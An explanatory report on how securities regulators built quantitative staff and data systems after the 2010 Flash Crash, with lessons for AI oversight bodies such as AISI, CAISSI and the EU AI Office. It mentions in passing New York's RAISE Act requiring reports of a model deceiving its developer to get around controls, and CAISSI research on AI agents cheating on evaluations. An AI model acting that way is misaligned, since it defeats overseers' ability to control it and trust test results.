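# How public bodies build the technical capacity to oversee advanced AI: lessons from securities regulators after algorithmic trading disruptions

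## The 2010 Flash Crash, the securities regulators and today's AI oversight bodies

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes during the afternoon and recovered most of that loss within the next quarter of an hour. The crash erased $860 billion of market value in less than 20 minutes, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC to propose enhancements for stock record-keeping this week*. No economic news explained such a fast fall. Fast trading software accounted for much of the activity. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, could not at first tell what that software had done. Their staffs published a final explanation on 30 September, nearly five months later, and researchers have disputed parts of it ever since.

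After the 2010 Flash Crash, securities regulators hired quantitative staff, bought and built analysis tools, required a national record of every order and brought cases that rested on trading data. The public bodies that oversee advanced AI now face a similar job, because private firms build systems that work faster than officials can follow, and those firms hold most of the information about them. Securities regulators have been working for sixteen years on how to see, understand and act on fast private technology, with mixed results.

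### Orders, order books and venues

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of a security. Five days after the crash, SEC chair Schapiro (2010) explained the main types to Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, so it may never be filled. A market order has no price limit and trades at the best price available, however bad. A stop-loss order stays inactive until the price falls to a set level, then becomes a market order to sell.

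A trading venue is any place where buy and sell orders meet, whether an exchange or an off-exchange system run by brokers or others. Each venue keeps an order book, a list of limit orders waiting to trade, ranked by price. The person who placed an order can cancel it until it trades. The quantity waiting in the book is the market's depth. A market with plenty of depth is liquid, meaning a large order can go through without moving the price much.

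To see why depth matters, suppose a book holds bids for 100 shares at $30.00 and 100 at $29.95, and then nothing until a single bid at one cent. If someone sends a market order to sell 300 shares, the first 200 sell for about $30 and the last 100 sell for a penny each. Order books did contain one-cent bids in 2010. Market makers, the firms that undertake to quote both a buying and a selling price, used these "stub quotes" as placeholders when they did not want to trade, assuming no order would ever reach them.

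In algorithmic trading, software decides when, where and how to place orders. The CFTC describes big investors using it to split a large trade into many small ones and get a better average price. High-frequency trading is the extreme form, in which the software sends and cancels many orders within fractions of a second. Schapiro told Congress that a single high-frequency firm could make more than a million trades in a day, and that estimates often attributed at least half of all share volume to such firms.

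Trading had also spread across more venues. The New York Stock Exchange handled 79.1% of the trading in its listed stocks in 2005 but only 25.1% by 2009, with the rest going to competitors. An order could now pass from one venue to another in milliseconds, triggering other firms' algorithms on the way.

### Twenty minutes on 6 May

According to the final account by the SEC and CFTC staffs, which MarketWatch reprinted in edited form as *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), worry about Greek government debt had been pushing prices down since the morning. By 2:30 p.m. buyers were getting scarce, especially in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini had dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

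At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already held. The staffs did not name the company, but others identified it as Waddell & Reed. It used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had previously needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of another large programme, in which people entered some of the orders by hand.

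The volume rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency firms probably bought many of the first contracts, but these firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand at once. They built up about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. During that time they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the market's volume. The extra volume made the algorithm sell faster, even though few of the new buyers meant to keep what they had bought. The E-mini lost about 3% over those four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheaper futures and sold matching shares or units of SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500 companies and trades like a share. Their trades spread the fall from Chicago to the stock exchanges.

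In the worst stretch, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The staffs called this a "hot-potato" effect. Waiting buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped a further 1.7%. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb.

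Individual shares then went through their own crisis. The fall had triggered the automatic pauses that many firms' trading systems make when prices move too far, and traders had to decide whether the prices on their screens were real. Some kept trading but offered worse quotes, while a significant number left the market. Brokers that normally fill small investors' orders themselves sent them to the exchanges instead, just as demand there was drying up, and market orders ended up trading at the stub quotes. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 at 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges agreed after the close to cancel those trades. The Dow Jones index ended the day down 3.2%,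 so closing prices alone would not have revealed the disruption.

On high-frequency traders the staffs reached a verdict that suited neither their critics nor their defenders. Gregg Berman, a physicist's sort of data man [sic]

 who had recently come to the SEC after almost 20 years in finance, gave the numbers in a speech that October. Seventeen high-frequency firms made between 40% and 50% of the dollar volume in shares that day, about their usual part, as Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, reported. About half of their orders took liquidity from the market and half supplied it. In the 15 minutes before 2:45 they became net sellers, roughly in line with everyone else, and afterwards their activity fell off sharply. Berman concluded that they had not directly caused the wave of selling but had ridden it down.

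### Why the reconstruction took months

Twelve days after the crash, the CFTC and SEC staffs published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which already described the large seller and listed half a dozen working hypotheses. The staffs had no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, but could not rule them out. They also warned that methods of collecting data across firms and venues were "neither standardized nor fully automated".

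The investigation then split into two halves that moved at very different speeds. The CFTC examined trading in the E-mini. Because that contract trades on one exchange, the agency had all the relevant data within a few weeks and a detailed analysis by early July. It found that depth close to the current price had looked stable for most of the day, so a trader watching the top of the order book had little cause for alarm. Across the full book, however, buy orders fell from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to under 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 at the worst moment.

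The SEC needed the same picture for thousands of stocks on many venues, to learn whether liquidity had vanished in those stocks first. It had plenty of records. Its proposed rule, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010), and its final rule, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), describe what each kind of record contained and what it lacked.

| Record available in 2010 | What it held | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
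| Electronic blue sheets | Completed trades with customer names, which brokers supplied on request | The time of the trade; any order that did not trade |
| Equity cleared reports | Daily trade counts and volume for each security and clearing firm | Times, customers and orders |
| FINRA's order audit trail | The stages of orders that member brokers handled in Nasdaq-listed and over-the-counter shares | The customer; events after an order reached an exchange |
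| New York Stock Exchange's order tracking system | The stages of orders in shares listed there | The customer; events after an order left for a non-member |
| Options exchanges' audit trails | Orders and trades in listed options | A common format; any link to share trading |

Joining these records was harder than collecting them. An order that moved from one exchange to another could get a new identifier at each, because no rule required the second exchange to keep the original. The same customer could also appear under different names at different brokers. SEC staff tried to rebuild the order books from the audit trails but failed because they could neither reliably remove duplicate orders nor put events from different sources into the right sequence. The staff wanted to measure demand, and one order for 1,000 shares that appeared in three files under three identifiers could be counted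 as 3,000 shares.

They fell back on order-book data from the four exchanges that could provide it: Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange, its sister exchange Arca, and BATS. The data contained more than 5.3 billion records, and every small change in the method of merging them took a lot of computer time to test. A dedicated team worked on it for three months, and the SEC did not have everything in one database until mid-August. The finished reconstruction covered an estimated 90% of the day's trade and order activity. Berman's team generally worked minute by minute, since people who knew the data had warned that nobody could reconstruct the day to the millisecond. That level of detail was enough to show that the liquidity crisis in shares had followed the one in the E-mini.

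The SEC wrote its account to support a rule requiring the industry to build a single shared record, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), so it had reason to emphasize the gaps. Berman was also campaigning for the CAT. Still, the difference between a few weeks for one exchange and three months for many is hard to dismiss as advocacy.

Even with better records, the SEC would have needed to interview market participants, because an audit trail does not record why a firm stops trading. Through June, July and early August, teams of 20 or more SEC staff interviewed trading firms, exchanges and fund managers for hours at a time, holding up to four interviews a day. They expected to hear about clashing exchange rules, which the preliminary report had treated as a leading possible cause. Instead, they mostly heard that firms had stopped trading because they had hit their own risk limits or no longer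 trusted the prices they saw.

### What later researchers disputed

Timing is the obvious weak point in the official account. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) recounts that Nanex, a market-data firm, examined the mutual fund's trades and found that its algorithm never took liquidity and made most of its sales after the market had hit bottom. The staffs' own figures support the second finding, since the algorithm had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. Berman replied that the order had influenced other traders rather than directly moving the price. On that view, it changed how high-frequency firms and other intermediaries behaved, and the effect took a few minutes to spread. This is plausible, but much harder to verify than a simple match between sales and price falls would have been.

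In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen offered a different mechanism, in which the arbitrage that normally keeps prices aligned across markets broke down. Yueshen explained in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices had drifted apart between venues just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to fall. The mutual fund was cut off from buyers elsewhere and had to sell to whoever was left in Chicago. At the widest point, sellers were offering the E-mini at more than 1% below what buyers were bidding for SPY. Yueshen put the fund's extra cost at between $98.6 million and $229.8 million and described the fund as a victim of the crash. The two researchers call their evidence for the mechanism "suggestive", which seems right for a single event.

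Aldrich and colleagues reached a view closer to the regulators', finding the staffs' explanation consistent with E-mini order messages recorded at millisecond resolution and covering ten price levels on each side of the order book. They doubted the US government's 2015 allegation that the London trader Navinder Sarao had helped cause the crash with orders he meant to cancel. His orders were deep in the book, where imbalances had little or no measurable relationship to later prices.

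Aldrich and colleagues also discovered that reports of SPY trades in the public data feed began to run late at about the moment the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to be labelled as delayed, and the recovery followed immediately. The staffs had concluded that data delays were not the primary factor, and most liquidity providers had told Berman that they relied on the exchanges' private feeds anyway. Aldrich and colleagues called their finding preliminary and could not tell whether the delays had helped cause the crash or were only a symptom of frantic trading.

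So better data narrowed the argument but didn't end it, because nobody can rerun 6 May and outside analysts couldn't see the specifications of the algorithms active that day. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2011) used audit-trail records to study the E-mini. These records show what the software did, but regulators can only infer why unless they can examine the code or question the people who wrote it.

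### Knight Capital

The second shock came from inside one firm, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight began using new order-routing software. A technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and on that server an instruction meant for the new code activated an old, unused function. The function kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had already traded. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost more than $460 million and needed rescue money from investors within days. According to the SEC's 2013 order, which came with a $12 million penalty, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails pointing to the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Unlike in 2010, the cause was clear, but it was a faulty software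 installation, which regulators could not have detected from even a perfect record of every order in the market until the damage had begun.

### The market regulators

The SEC writes rules for the stock and stock-option markets, inspects firms and brings enforcement cases. It also supervises self-regulatory organizations (SROs), the exchanges and associations that do much of the daily policing of their own members. The largest such association is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers and is funded by them. The CFTC plays a similar role for futures and most other derivatives, so staff from both agencies had to investigate the Flash Crash. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has regulated both financial firms and the markets they trade in since 2013, when it took over from an earlier regulator.

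All four can make or enforce binding rules. That is not true of most of the bodies now working on advanced AI.

### The AI oversight bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that runs model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. It advises ministers and developers on the results but does not enforce rules. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025.

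Its US counterpart has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The last change must be recent, because the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, still uses the name CAISI.

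According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and help industry write voluntary standards. The evaluations concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISSI is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". No securities regulator has a mandate quite like that, and CAISSI is not an AI equivalent of the SEC.

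The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The Act uses this term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The Office can demand information and evaluate models itself, and the Commission can fine their providers.

New York will soon have an AI enforcer too. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act covers developers of frontier models, the most capable systems, and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to implement it. The office can write rules, and it reports to the department's superintendent, according to IRMI's *The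 New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The law firm Davis Polk reads the Act as having the office enforce some provisions against large developers and the state's Attorney General enforce others. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the department, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Because this newest AI enforcer will sit within a financial regulator, the comparison with securities regulators may have practical relevance there.

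The comparison has one large limit, which is that trading leaves standard records of discrete events. When someone places, changes, cancels or executes an order, the record includes the time, quantity and price, and these fields mean much the same for every trader. The SEC's files in 2010 were disorganized, but the events they covered had been recorded.

A model's capabilities leave no such trace in advance. To find out whether a model can break into a well-defended network, evaluators have to set it tasks, give it tools and time, and score what it does. A poor score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the test was a bad one. A good score can also mislead, and CAISSI has published research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations. The methods are still unsettled, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that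 an AI system gives to the person using it. Stockbrokers' order records have faults, but they have had a prescribed format since the 1990s. AI developers' logs of how people use their models are closer to a trading record, but each company keeps them in its own way and outsiders rarely see them.

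## Recruiting and paying technical staff

The SEC has traditionally hired lawyers and accountants (Bloomberg Law, *White*, 2014). To reconstruct the Flash Crash, it needed people who could merge billions of order records and then question trading firms about what they found. Over the next few years, the SEC gathered such people in an economics division, a research office under Gregg Berman, a quantitative unit for examinations and a detection centre within its enforcement staff. It could hire them under exceptions to the ordinary federal rules and pay them on its own scale. Britain's AISI has since obtained similar flexibility, while the EU AI Office and CAISSI work under tighter constraints.

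### Where the SEC put its quantitative staff

The SEC created its economics division in September 2009, before the Flash Crash, and gave it its present name, the Division of Economic and Risk Analysis, in 2013, according to the SEC's *Statement on DERA's 10th Anniversary* (2019). The SEC was enlarging a group it already had. A-Team Insight's *SEC Names Kathleen Weiss Hanley as Deputy Chief Economist* reported that the division took over three existing offices, which had handled economic analysis, risk assessment and machine-readable company filings. The SEC's chief economist in 2008, James Overdahl, had previously held the same job at the CFTC, according to the staff biographies in the SEC's *Office of Economic Analysis*.

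By June 2023 the division had over 170 staff, including more than 100 economists with PhDs, its director told Congress (*Statement of Jessica Wachter*, 2023). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 191 in October 2024 (*Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2026). Only some of them study trading. Much of the division's work is estimating the costs and benefits of proposed rules, and another large part is calculating illegal profits and testifying in court. In November 2026 the SEC's *About the Division of Economic and Risk Analysis* listed 23 people in the office that studies how markets work, 34 in the office that supports litigation, and 10 in the office that builds analytics and AI tools. The total of 191 is therefore a poor guide to how many staff could analyze a trading algorithm.

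Gregg Berman's group, the Office of Analytics and Research, was in the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets, which writes the rules for exchanges and brokers. The SEC set it up in 2012 and Berman ran it from January 2013 until April 2015, according to Markets Media's *Gregg Berman, assoc. director of trading and markets at SEC* (2015). He had helped manage hedge funds and was a founding partner of RiskMetrics, a firm that sold risk analysis. WatersTechnology's *SEC Lines Up Analytics Firepower with Berman Hire* reported that his office was trying to recruit Wall Street analysts for one to two years and would let them work in New York instead of Washington. The magazine attributed the short terms to a general bar on permanent jobs for non-lawyers. The SEC's *Data Visualization and Market Structure Analyst Job* (2026) shows that the same office was advertising permanent analyst posts in April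 2026, so that explanation looks wrong, at least as a description of SEC hiring today.

The best-documented recruitment drive was among the SEC's examinations staff, who visit regulated firms to check their compliance. Their Quantitative Analytics Unit started in April 2012 and grew from eight people to 16 in about six months of 2014. About 70% had PhDs. They included a former NASA scientist who had studied black holes, someone who had traded for investment banks and a hedge fund, and a mathematician who had designed and sold a computer game. The unit's head, Erozan Kurtas, told Bloomberg Law that he had interviewed more than 100 people to hire a handful. Candidates went through four or five rounds of interviews, gave presentations, and solved mathematics puzzles and computer science questions, much as they would at a hedge fund. By the end of 2014 the unit had supported more than 70 examinations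 and at least 12 enforcement investigations. Kurtas thought the SEC needed dozens more such specialists to catch up with the industry.

In 2010 the SEC's Division of Enforcement created five specialized units, including a Market Abuse Unit. That unit houses the Analysis and Detection Center, which searches trading records for suspicious patterns. Arnold & Porter (2019), a law firm, describes the centre as a virtual and decentralized group of industry specialists, meaning that its members worked as a team without sharing an office. New England Biz Law Update (2018) says that the specialists had trading experience and dates the centre to early 2011, while Fortune's *Here's How the SEC Is Using Big Data to Catch Insider Trading* (2016) dates it to 2010. None of these accounts gives its size. WatersTechnology's *SEC Announces Quant Analysis Unit* reported that the division later added the Center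 for Risk and Quantitative Analytics to support field staff and look for patterns of fraud.

### A central unit or specialists beside investigators

The SEC spread its quantitative staff across the agency, so it did not have to choose between one strong central unit and specialists in every team. Statisticians in a central unit share tools, check each other's work and report to managers who can judge statistics, but they may hear about a case or a rule late. Specialists who sit with investigators learn what counts as evidence and which records firms actually keep. But if a team of lawyers has only one or two specialists, nobody nearby can tell whether their analysis is any good, and the team loses their knowledge when they leave.

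Members of Kurtas's unit wrote software together and also went on site with ordinary examiners. "We are examiners at the end of the day," Kurtas said. About 1,000 SEC employees, roughly a quarter of the agency, were soon using the trade-analysis tool the unit had built, probably in part because the programmers had watched examiners struggle with off-the-shelf business software.

The economics division reached a similar compromise for court cases. Its litigation office grew from nine people to 26 in three years and placed some staff in five regional offices, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Names Associate Director in the Division of Economic and Risk Analysis*. Those staff still reported to economists but worked near the lawyers bringing the cases.

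There is some evidence that experts get left out of rulemaking. *The Inspector General's Statement on the SEC's Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) describes an audit of SEC rules written between 2018 and 2022. Some divisions and offices had not always taken part in rulemaking within their expertise, and some staff worried that they had too little data and time for economic analysis. The audit shows that an agency can employ the right people and still fail to consult them, though it did not compare central with embedded staff.

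SEC officials have credited both arrangements with enforcement cases. Craig Lewis, then the chief economist, attributed four actions involving hedge funds to warnings from a quantitative model, according to *Quant Congress USA*. Fortune reported in 2016 that the Analysis and Detection Center's data work had led to nine insider trading cases since 2014, about 7% of all such cases the SEC had brought. These figures do not show which arrangement works better, because they cover different kinds of misconduct and nobody has published the staff time or the number of false leads behind each.

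### The hiring law

In ordinary competitive hiring, a US agency advertises a post, rates every applicant against published criteria, gives preference to veterans and picks from the best-rated group. These rules guard against favouritism, but they slow hiring, and the first person to sort the applications may be unable to judge a candidate's code.

In 2003, Congress let the SEC appoint accountants, economists and securities compliance examiners without following the competitive hiring rules. Federal agencies could already hire lawyers this way. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, extended the SEC's exception to jobs requiring specialized knowledge of market structure, surveillance or information technology. Most of the quantitative jobs described above could fit that wording.

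It is hard to tell whether the exceptions made hiring faster, because the SEC did not measure the whole process. The federal personnel office counts from the day a manager asks to fill a post until the day the new employee starts. The SEC started counting later, when the manager and the personnel staff had agreed what the job required, and stopped when the appointment letter went out. Sharek (2025), the agency's deputy inspector general for audits, warned in *Final Management Letter* that this could make hiring look quicker than it was and prevented comparison with the rest of government. In a survey for the same audit, two decades after Congress passed the first exception, most hiring managers who replied named the complexity of the process as one of their three main difficulties, along with tight timelines and a small pool of candidates.

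Sharek also looked at how the SEC found its applicants. In the 2023 fiscal year, the SEC spent $73,761 on 16 outlets, mostly professional associations and legal publications, which produced 77 applicants and one hire. SEC personnel said they used paid outlets for posts that were hard to fill or critical to the mission. Of the 1,050 applicants who said they had heard about a job from a friend at the SEC, 65 were hired. That is about 6%, compared with less than 1% of the 12,967 who came through USAJOBS, the government's job site. The applicants reported these sources themselves, and the figures cover every kind of SEC job. Friends of current employees may also simply be better qualified. But their recommendations cost nothing, and for rare skills they may reach people who never look at a government job site.

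### Pay at the SEC, the CFTC and their competitors

Most federal employees are on the General Schedule, a common pay scale with a fairly low ceiling. Congress took the SEC off it in January 2002 and the CFTC a few months later, so both agencies could pay about as much as the federal banking regulators.

The SEC pays a basic salary for each grade plus a percentage for the cost of labour in each city. Grade 14 had a basic range of $113,183 to $191,752 in 2025, according to the SEC's *Compensation Overview*. The 33.94% addition for Washington raised that range to $151,597 to $256,833. In April 2026, the economics division offered the same range for a mathematician to build AI tools (SEC, *AI Engineer (Mathematician) Job in Washington, DC*, 2026).

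At grade 16, the SEC's pay cap begins to limit salaries. The top of the Washington range would have been about $294,000 in 2025, but the SEC capped pay at $289,400 for everyone below its senior officers, who could earn up to $318,642. The cap appears to have risen since. The SEC's *Data Scientist (AI) Job in Washington, DC* (2026) lists a maximum of $292,300 for a grade 16 post, the same as the Vice President's salary that year (Federal Register, 2026). The most senior technical specialists therefore have little room for a raise unless they go into management.

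The CFTC reaches the same limit one grade lower. The CFTC's *Budget Officer Job in Washington, DC* (2026) lists a range of $211,807 to $292,300 for grade 15. That job was administrative, but the grade determines the pay range. The CFTC also considers how scarce a candidate's talents are when it sets a starting salary. The SEC's published method is based on experience and education, which makes it less useful for hiring a highly talented 26-year-old programmer.

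FINRA is a private corporation, and the FCA is a company funded by fees on the firms it regulates. Each sets its own staff pay and does not have to follow a government scale.

| Employer and post | Annual pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, AI engineer, grade 14, Washington | $151,597 to $256,833 | Advertised April 2026 |
| SEC, data scientist (AI), grade 16, Washington | $174,859 to $292,300 | Advertised June 2026 |
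| CFTC, grade 15, Washington | $211,807 to $292,300 | Advertised April 2026 |
| US Commerce Department, top professional band | Up to $197,200 | 2026 pay tables |
| AISI, researchers and engineers, levels 3 to 7 | £65,000 to £145,000 | Advertised summer 2026 |
| EU AI Office, recent postings | About $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed | Reported autumn 2025 |

None of these employers can match the highest private-sector pay. Jane Street, a large trading firm, has in recent years advertised quantitative jobs for new graduates in New York at a base salary of $300,000, before any bonus. A graduate there could start above the maximum salary for a senior SEC data scientist. Regulators can still recruit, because most people with these skills do not work at Jane Street, and some who have already made their money want to do something else. One of Kurtas's colleagues said as much about the examinations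 unit, where several members had already had careers in the industry. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, told Bloomberg that regulators needed "computer geniuses who failed as algorithmic traders" and were willing to switch sides (Bain, in *As Robots Invade Wall Street, Slow-Footed Regulators Lose Ground*).

### Turnover and morale at the SEC

If pay above the ordinary federal scale has any effect, it should help retain staff. Sharek found that the SEC's turnover was consistently low for 13 years. In the 2025 fiscal year it jumped to 17.8%, more than five times the previous year's rate, after the government offered staff incentives to resign or retire. That implies turnover of less than 4% the year before, which is very low for people with marketable skills.

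Morale was low for part of that time. IR Impact's *SEC troubled by 'low morale' and 'distrust', study finds* (2013) reported that GAO had described widespread dissatisfaction, poor communication and distrust at the SEC, which ranked 19th out of 22 agencies of similar size for employee satisfaction. The SEC carried out all 11 recommendations from that review and three later ones, and by 2024 it ranked fourth of 25. It therefore kept its staff both when they were unhappy and when they were fairly content. This is consistent with pay helping to retain them, although job security, pensions and a weak market for financial jobs after the 2008 crisis would have had the same effect.

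GAO could also learn only a limited amount about the quality of the workforce. Of the 61 employees it interviewed in 2025, 43 said the SEC's pass-or-fail appraisals did not meaningfully distinguish good performance from ordinary. An agency with a hard ceiling on pay has few other ways to reward an outstanding programmer. Twenty employees thought the end of routine remote work would make it harder to keep or attract staff, which may matter more for data scientists than for examiners who have to visit firms anyway.

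About 95% of the hiring managers who responded in 2022, and 97% in 2023, agreed that new recruits to the SEC's most important occupations met their expectations. These figures don't cover candidates who turned the SEC down or posts it could not fill. Budget limits had stopped most hiring by the end of September 2023. In the 2025 fiscal year, the economics division lost 12% of its staff, compared with 18% for the whole agency and 22% for the Division of Trading and Markets, home of Berman's old office. GAO does not break these losses down by skill, so the figures don't show whether quantitative staff were more or less likely to leave.

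### The revolving door

An agency that recruits from industry must expect people to go back. According to NIRI, the investor relations association, Berman went from the SEC to the accounting firm Ernst & Young and then to the hedge fund firm Citadel. Daniel Hawke, a former chief of the Market Abuse Unit, joined Arnold & Porter, whose lawyers write about how the SEC detects insider trading. The DI Wire's *SEC Deputy Director and Deputy Chief Economist Leaving Risk Analysis Division* reported that Jennifer Marietta-Westberg was leaving for the private sector after ten years.

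Critics worry that regulators go easy on firms that might later employ them, or treat former colleagues more favorably. *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that over 400 former SEC employees filed almost 2,000 notices between 2001 and 2010 saying that they intended to represent a client or employer before the agency. These filings show that former staff had many opportunities to influence the SEC, but not how often they did.

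Evidence of actual favours comes from patent examination, a field in which researchers can compare many similar decisions. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. This is among the cleanest tests so far, and the result should worry any agency whose staff make many small discretionary decisions about a few possible employers.

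The opposing argument is that future employers want skill, and enforcers show it best by winning hard cases. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) examined this using the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. On average, the lawyers who later moved to firms that defend clients against the SEC had pursued their cases more aggressively, which supports the skill argument. The study also found some signs of leniency, particularly among lawyers based in Washington.

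That reassuring average may not apply to quantitative staff. Potential employers can see a lawyer's toughness in public judgments and settlements, but much of a data analyst's work stays inside the agency, so they have less reason to reward it. Analysts also have commercially valuable knowledge, such as which patterns set off a surveillance alert, although they rarely decide whom to charge. None of these studies examined the people who write surveillance software, and one career such as Berman's is too little evidence to make up for that.

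People also move between the SEC and universities, which draws less attention. Joshua White, chief economist since January 2026, worked in the economics division between 2012 and 2018 as an economist, visiting scholar and consultant, according to Mondo Visione's *Joshua T. White Named SEC Chief Economist* (2025). Marietta-Westberg also arrived as a visiting scholar. Academics compare a government salary with a professor's salary, not a trader's, and scholars who go back to a university do not usually have clients with business before the agency. Universities are therefore a useful source of economists, but less useful for finding engineers who know how trading systems run from day to day.

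### AISI: exceptions to open competition and a technical allowance

Britain's AISI faces the same competition from better-paid private jobs, with even less time to fill a post. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says AI specialists normally expect to start work within a week of applying. The Commission regulates appointments to the UK civil service, which must normally be on merit after fair and open competition, but a 2010 law lets it make exceptions where the needs of the service justify them.

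In 2024, AISI and its parent department asked the Commission for help, arguing that the institute had to be running quickly and needed skills that did not exist elsewhere in government. The Commission piloted "class approvals". Instead of deciding each exception separately, it approved a small number of appointments in advance, provided they stayed within set limits on the type of role and how AISI chose people. AISI had to interview candidates on technical ability and behaviour, and report regularly on its use of the approvals. The Commission monitored compliance and raised the number of appointments allowed as its confidence grew. It has since extended class approvals to other organizations. It also publishes every exception it approves at Pay Band 2, a senior civil service level, and above.

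AISI's allowance is easier to adjust than the SEC's exceptions because the Commission can tighten or widen it in response to results, whereas Congress wrote the SEC's list of occupations into law. But exceptional appointments of this kind give departments specialist skills for a fixed period, so AISI may have to find another route to keep the same people a few years after hiring them. The Commission is also a regulator describing its own success, and it does not say how many people AISI hired this way or how long each hire took.

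The AI Security Institute's second measure is the technical allowance, a payment on top of the civil service salary. In its *Misuse Red Team* job advertisement, which closed on 30 September 2026, the base salary at level 3 is £39,850, and an allowance of between £25,150 and £35,150 brings total pay to between £65,000 and £75,000. The allowance raises take-home pay without adding to the future pension bill, because the employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary only, or about £11,500. On the full £75,000, the contribution would be about £21,700.

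The allowance matters even more at senior levels. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary of £74,605 and differ only in the allowance, which makes up nearly half of the £145,000 paid at level 7. That total is roughly $196,000 at autumn 2025 exchange rates, well below what the SEC can pay a data scientist, even though AISI describes itself as the best-funded team of its kind in the world. British salaries are generally lower, but AISI recruits from the same few American companies as everyone else.

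The AI Security Institute (AISI) also offers early access to unreleased models, freedom to publish and work that directly reaches ministers. Some recruits have come from the big developers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* mentions Geoffrey Irving, who came from DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI. AISI will consider almost any nationality for many technical jobs, but fewer people are eligible for work that involves sensitive systems. AISI's July 2026 job advert *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* required a security clearance and said candidates should normally have lived in the UK for five years.

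By August 2025, two years after its founding, AISI employed about 250 people, around 90 of them technical. It helped that the institute was already operating when class approvals began in 2024, and that it had money and no enforcement duties. The figures still show that a government can build a technical group of that size quickly when it is willing to make exceptions to its own pay and hiring rules.

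### The EU AI Office: citizenship, contracts and a shifting headcount

The EU AI Office began in 2024, with far more legal responsibility than AISI and fewer ways to attract people. In autumn 2025, Transformer reported that the office's recent job postings offered salaries between $55,000 and $120,000. Low taxes on EU staff made these salaries worth more than they looked, but pay at leading AI companies could reach seven figures, and the Commission's rigid pay scales left managers little room to negotiate.

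Recruits must also be EU citizens. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that the pool of European AI talent was very small and that the best people often preferred the United States, London or Paris to Brussels. Member states also want a fair balance of nationalities, which complicates the choice further, although András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, thought this was more a political wish than a formal rule. Hiring took several months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. At least two people left the EU office for AISI in 2025, while Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved from AISI to the office's safety unit.

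Senior posts were especially slow to fill. Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the job was still vacant in autumn 2025. Alessandro Abate of Oxford University held the post by about 1 August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

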